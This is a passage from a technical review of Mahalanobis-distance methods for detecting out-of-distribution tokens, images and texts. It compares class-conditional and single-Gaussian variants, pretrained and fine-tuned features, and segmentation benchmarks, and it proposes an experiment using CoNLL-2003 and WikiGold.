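A deliberately simple example has one feature and two tags. Determiners make up 90% of the training tokens and have a variance of 0.1. Nouns make up the other 10% and have a variance of 9. The shared variance is

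$$0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 9 = 0.99$$

so dividing by it changes almost nothing. An ordinary noun, one standard deviation from the nouns' centre, gets a distance of about 3. A foreign function word half a unit from the determiners' centre gets 0.5, although it lies 1.6 of the determiners' own standard deviations away. The detector would flag the ordinary noun long before the foreign word.

With these numbers and Gaussian class distributions, the foreign word still outranks about 81% of familiar tokens with the shared variance, compared with 89% with separate variances. The loss is limited because only a tenth of the familiar tokens are nouns. Precision falls more. If such words make up 7.7% of all tokens, a threshold that just catches them has a precision of 31% with the shared variance and 42% with separate ones. Both losses could be larger in a real tagger with 128 features, where a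 noun can deviate in many directions at once.

*Detecting and Learning the Unknown in Semantic Segmentation* (2022) defines the distance for image pixels with a separate covariance matrix for each class. Separate matrices have a drawback too, because almost anything near a broad class then counts as a member of it. If the centres of the determiners and the nouns are 6 units apart, a foreign word a quarter of the way from the determiners' centre to the nouns' is 4.7 standard deviations from the determiners but only 1.5 from the nouns, so it looks like an ordinary noun.

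In a test on images, Ren and colleagues replaced the Gaussian for each CIFAR-100 class with a normalizing flow, which can fit more complex shapes. The AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 images rose only from 74.9% to 76.1%, so the Gaussian assumption explained little of the detector's weakness on this pair of datasets.

Results on requests to dialogue systems give some support to the idea that uniform classes help. In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, Podolskiy and colleagues compared a fine-tuned RoBERTa with a convolutional network that starts from fixed word vectors. On CLINC150, RoBERTa's class centres were almost perpendicular to one another and varied in length by about 1%. The convolutional network's centres pointed in more similar directions and varied in length by 6%. On Snips, with some request types held out, Mahalanobis distance scored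 higher than softmax confidence when using RoBERTa's features (97.6% against 95.3%). It scored lower with the convolutional network (87.1% against 93.7%), though that network's results varied widely between splits. The networks also differ in size and pretraining, so the shape of the classes may not be the reason.

This explanation also fits the many false alarms on titles and other varied slots in slot filling. But unequal classes can't fully explain the failure on tweets, because the single-Gaussian distance doesn't use classes and also failed there.

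### Which directions carry the signal

The Mahalanobis distance gives extra weight to directions in which the training data vary little. Whether this helps detection depends on the directions in which out-of-distribution inputs differ from the training data.

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, tried to explain why the detector works on images even though it assumes that all classes share a covariance matrix, which real classes don't. Softmax classifiers compare features largely by their angle, so each class tends to spread out from a common centre in its own direction. Kamoi and Kobayashi propose that the detector succeeds because of directions in feature space that the classifier barely uses.

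To test this, they sorted the 512 directions in the features of a CIFAR-10 network by variance and calculated the distance from only some of them:

$$d_S^2(z) = \sum_{j \in S} \frac{y_j^2}{\lambda_j}$$

Here $y_j$ is the deviation from the class centre along direction $j$, $\lambda_j$ is the variance in that direction, and $S$ is the chosen set of directions. The foreign images showed house numbers. The experiment also measured how well a simple classifier could recognise the ten familiar classes from each set of directions.

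| Directions used | AUROC for foreign images | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 93.92% | 94.1% |
| First 9 | 88.09% | 94.1% |
| Remaining 503 | 94.05% | 20.5% |

The first nine directions were enough for classification, and the remaining directions were enough for detection. The classification test left the class centres in the data, so the two columns don't use exactly the same directions, but the contrast between them is too large for this to matter much.

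A single-Gaussian distance also had an AUROC of 93.92%, so using class labels did not improve detection in this test. Results varied when several layers were combined. On out-of-distribution datasets not used for tuning, class centres were about 4 to 5 points better than a single centre for a CIFAR-10 network, but 2 to 3 points worse for a CIFAR-100 network. Podolskiy and colleagues likewise found little difference between the two methods on dialogue requests.

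If the distance and the classifier use different information, combining the distance with a confidence score should help, and it did. In one CIFAR-100 test without tuning on the foreign set, ODIN reached an AUROC of 68.2%, the single-Gaussian distance reached 74.1%, and the two combined reached 86.3%.

DIME looks for foreign inputs in much the same place. It discards the $k$ leading directions and measures what remains. Leaving aside that DIME does not subtract a mean, the two scores differ only in the division by the variance:

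$$\text{DIME}^2 = \sum_{j>k} y_j^2, \qquad d_{j>k}^2 = \sum_{j>k}\frac{y_j^2}{\lambda_j}$$

DIME depends mostly on the leftover directions with the most variance, whereas the Mahalanobis version weights every leftover direction equally, including those with almost no variance.

DIME's success on tweet tokens therefore fits Kamoi and Kobayashi's explanation. But the within-plane distance, which uses only the leading directions, also worked on tweets. The single-Gaussian distance uses all the directions, so it may have failed because of noise from the many directions with very little variance.

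Such noise can make a detector much less accurate. Suppose a foreign token's squared distance is on average 9 units larger than a familiar token's. With 10 independent directions, the AUROC is about 85%. Adding 118 directions in which the two groups look the same lowers it to about 65%. Sjögren and Trygg did not break their distances down by direction, so it is only a guess that this happened with their tagger. Padding could have distorted the covariance matrix in a similar way.

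The useful directions also change from one test to another. For CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, Ren and colleagues found the signal in the 120 directions of greatest variance, nearly the opposite of what Kamoi and Kobayashi found with house numbers. In Podolskiy and colleagues' fine-tuned RoBERTa, unfamiliar requests stood out from about the 150th direction onwards, and the familiar data had 150 classes. Neither the same model before fine-tuning nor the convolutional network showed this split. A fixed rule such as DIME's 99% threshold may therefore work for one tagger and fail for another.

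### Pretrained features and features learned from scratch

A pretrained model has learned about many kinds of text before it sees the task. In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) measured the class-conditional Mahalanobis distance using RoBERTa's features without any fine-tuning. With newsgroup posts as the familiar data, the AUROC was at least 99% on all seven foreign datasets. With long movie reviews as the familiar data and short ones as the foreign data, it was 99.6%, compared with 89.3% after ordinary fine-tuning.

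New classes from the same source gave the opposite result. On news topics left out of the training data, the pretrained features reached 55.0%, and fine-tuning raised this to 87.7%. Uppaal and colleagues explain that a pretrained model groups texts by their source. Fine-tuning splits the group from the training source into one cluster per class, and texts from other sources often end up between the clusters they most resemble.

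The near-perfect detector used class centres, so these results count against the idea that class centres are unsuited to domain shift. However, the centres may not have mattered much, because before fine-tuning the model has not been trained to separate the classes. Their centres therefore probably lie close together, and the distance behaves much like one computed from a single Gaussian.

To find the cause of the loss on new domains, Chen and colleagues repeatedly tested RoBERTa's features while it learned to classify short movie reviews. They measured how well the features revealed a sentence's length and whether its word order had been disturbed. Both kinds of information faded during training, while the detection of long reviews got worse. The researchers then tried to protect the pretrained features by training the output layer first and the whole network afterwards. With the threshold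 set to accept 95% of familiar texts, the share of unfamiliar texts accepted fell from 81.0% to 60.3% on new domains. This supports their explanation, though the share was only 29.9% with the untouched pretrained features. On new classes, the two-stage training raised the share from 33.9% to 41.6%.

Some of this evidence may apply only weakly to single tokens. The long reviews average about 230 tokens and the short ones 19, so a detector can do well using length alone. A token's vector may reflect the length of its sentence, but probably less than a vector for the whole text does. The studies by Chen and Uppaal also use the same version of RoBERTa and the same two sets of movie reviews, so they are not fully independent.

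Neither study trained a network from scratch, but the 2021 tagger was trained only to tag a treebank, so it had no pretrained features to lose. On Danish tweets, BERT models did far better than LSTMs trained from scratch, but they also took longer stretches of text as input. A pretrained tagger would plausibly have given the class-conditional distance better features for detecting tweets, but none of these experiments tested this.

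Fine-tuning also helps detect new classes in images. Ren and colleagues found that fine-tuning a Vision Transformer on CIFAR-100 raised the AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 images from 67.2% to 94.4%. But training for too long can make detection worse. When they fine-tuned BERT on DNA sequences, the distance's AUROC peaked early at 77.5% and ended at 55.9%. Uppaal and colleagues suggest stopping early as a compromise between detection and accuracy.

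Chen and colleagues kept both sets of features by combining the distances from the pretrained and fine-tuned models into one score. Averaged over their eight tests, the share of out-of-distribution texts accepted was 8.1 percentage points lower than with the best earlier method. A tagger could use the same approach, but it would have to run a second, unmodified encoder on each sentence.

### Dense labels without text

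Sequence labelling differs from the usual image tests in that the input is text and every item in it has a label. Semantic segmentation differs only in the second way, because it labels every pixel of an image. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) tested softmax confidence and the Mahalanobis distance on networks that had learned 19 classes from Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. The detectors had to find pixels belonging to unfamiliar objects, such as animals or stuffed toys on the road.

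The base rates below are approximations based on the published shares of pixels. The false alarm rate is the share of familiar pixels flagged at a threshold that catches 95% of foreign pixels.

| Test | Base rate | AUPR, softmax | AUPR, distance | False alarms, softmax | False alarms, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly21 | 14% | 28.0% | 20.0% | 72.0% | 87.0% |
| RoadObstacle21 | 0.3% | 15.7% | 20.9% | 16.6% | 13.1% |
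| Fishyscapes LostAndFound | 0.3% | 5.6% | 32.9% | 40.5% | 8.7% |
| LostAndFound, filtered | 0.8% | 30.1% | 55.0% | 33.2% | 12.9% |

The distance beat softmax confidence on three of the four tests, by a wide margin on two of them, so dense labelling alone doesn't make it fail. Text alone doesn't either, given the results on whole documents. The distance can also fail without dense labelling or text, since Sjögren and Trygg's class-conditional version missed random noise in ordinary image classification.

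Chan and colleagues conclude more generally that detectors designed for image classification don't work well when applied to pixels. The best specialised method in their comparison reached an AUPR of 85.5% on RoadAnomaly21 after training with foreign images. These scores are no longer the state of the art. A method in *Open-World Semantic Segmentation Including Class Similarity* (2024) later took first place on three of the benchmark's five measures.

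They attribute the distance's weak results to domain shift. The LostAndFound images were taken with a setup like that of Cityscapes, while the RoadAnomaly21 images come from the web and show places around the world. This explanation fits the table fairly well, except that they describe the effect as particularly strong on RoadObstacle21, where the distance still did better than softmax confidence.

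In RoadAnomaly21, the ordinary roads and cars also come from the new source, and the detector should accept them. If the distance reacts to this domain shift, it raises false alarms, whereas in the tests on tweets the same reaction would have been a success. The distance seems to have been too sensitive to a change of source on pixels and not sensitive enough on tokens, so the two failures probably have different causes. Chan and colleagues did not test a single-centre distance, so their results can't show whether class information helped.

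### An experiment that would separate the causes

The newswire of CoNLL-2003 and the Wikipedia text of WikiGold, which share their four entity types, are enough to vary the kind of shift while keeping the task the same. One could withhold a type, such as organisations, by deleting every training sentence that contains it. The test entities then fall into four groups:

| Source | Known type | Withheld type |
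|---|---|---|
| Newswire | Familiar | New type only |
| Wikipedia | New domain only | Both |

Sentences from the two sources should have the same range of lengths, so that the detector can't rely on length.

The features should come from one Transformer in three states: pretrained only, fine-tuned for entity recognition, and trained for it from random weights. For each state, one would measure the distance to the tag centres, to a single overall centre, and to the centres of clusters found without labels. If there are as many clusters as tags, comparing the cluster and tag distances would show whether the labels matter or having several centres is enough. One should also vary the number of directions used to calculate each distance, for both single tokens and sentence averages. Every estimate must exclude padding, and out-of-distribution text must not influence any setting.

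The explanations predict different results:

- If fine-tuning removes information about the source, Wikipedia tokens should be easy to detect with the pretrained features and hard with the fine-tuned ones, whatever the centres.
- If broad classes are the problem, splitting O and the other broad tags into clusters should improve detection without any change to the network.
- If directions with little variance drown out the signal, leaving them out should rescue the tag-centre and single-centre distances alike.
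- If the lack of pretraining caused the failure on tweets, the network trained from random weights should do badly on Wikipedia tokens even where the fine-tuned one does well.

Withholding each of the four types in turn requires eight training runs, four for the fine-tuned network and four for the one trained from random weights. The pretrained features need no training, and all the distances can be calculated afterwards from stored features. Repeating the test on tweets would show whether the results hold for a larger change of style.
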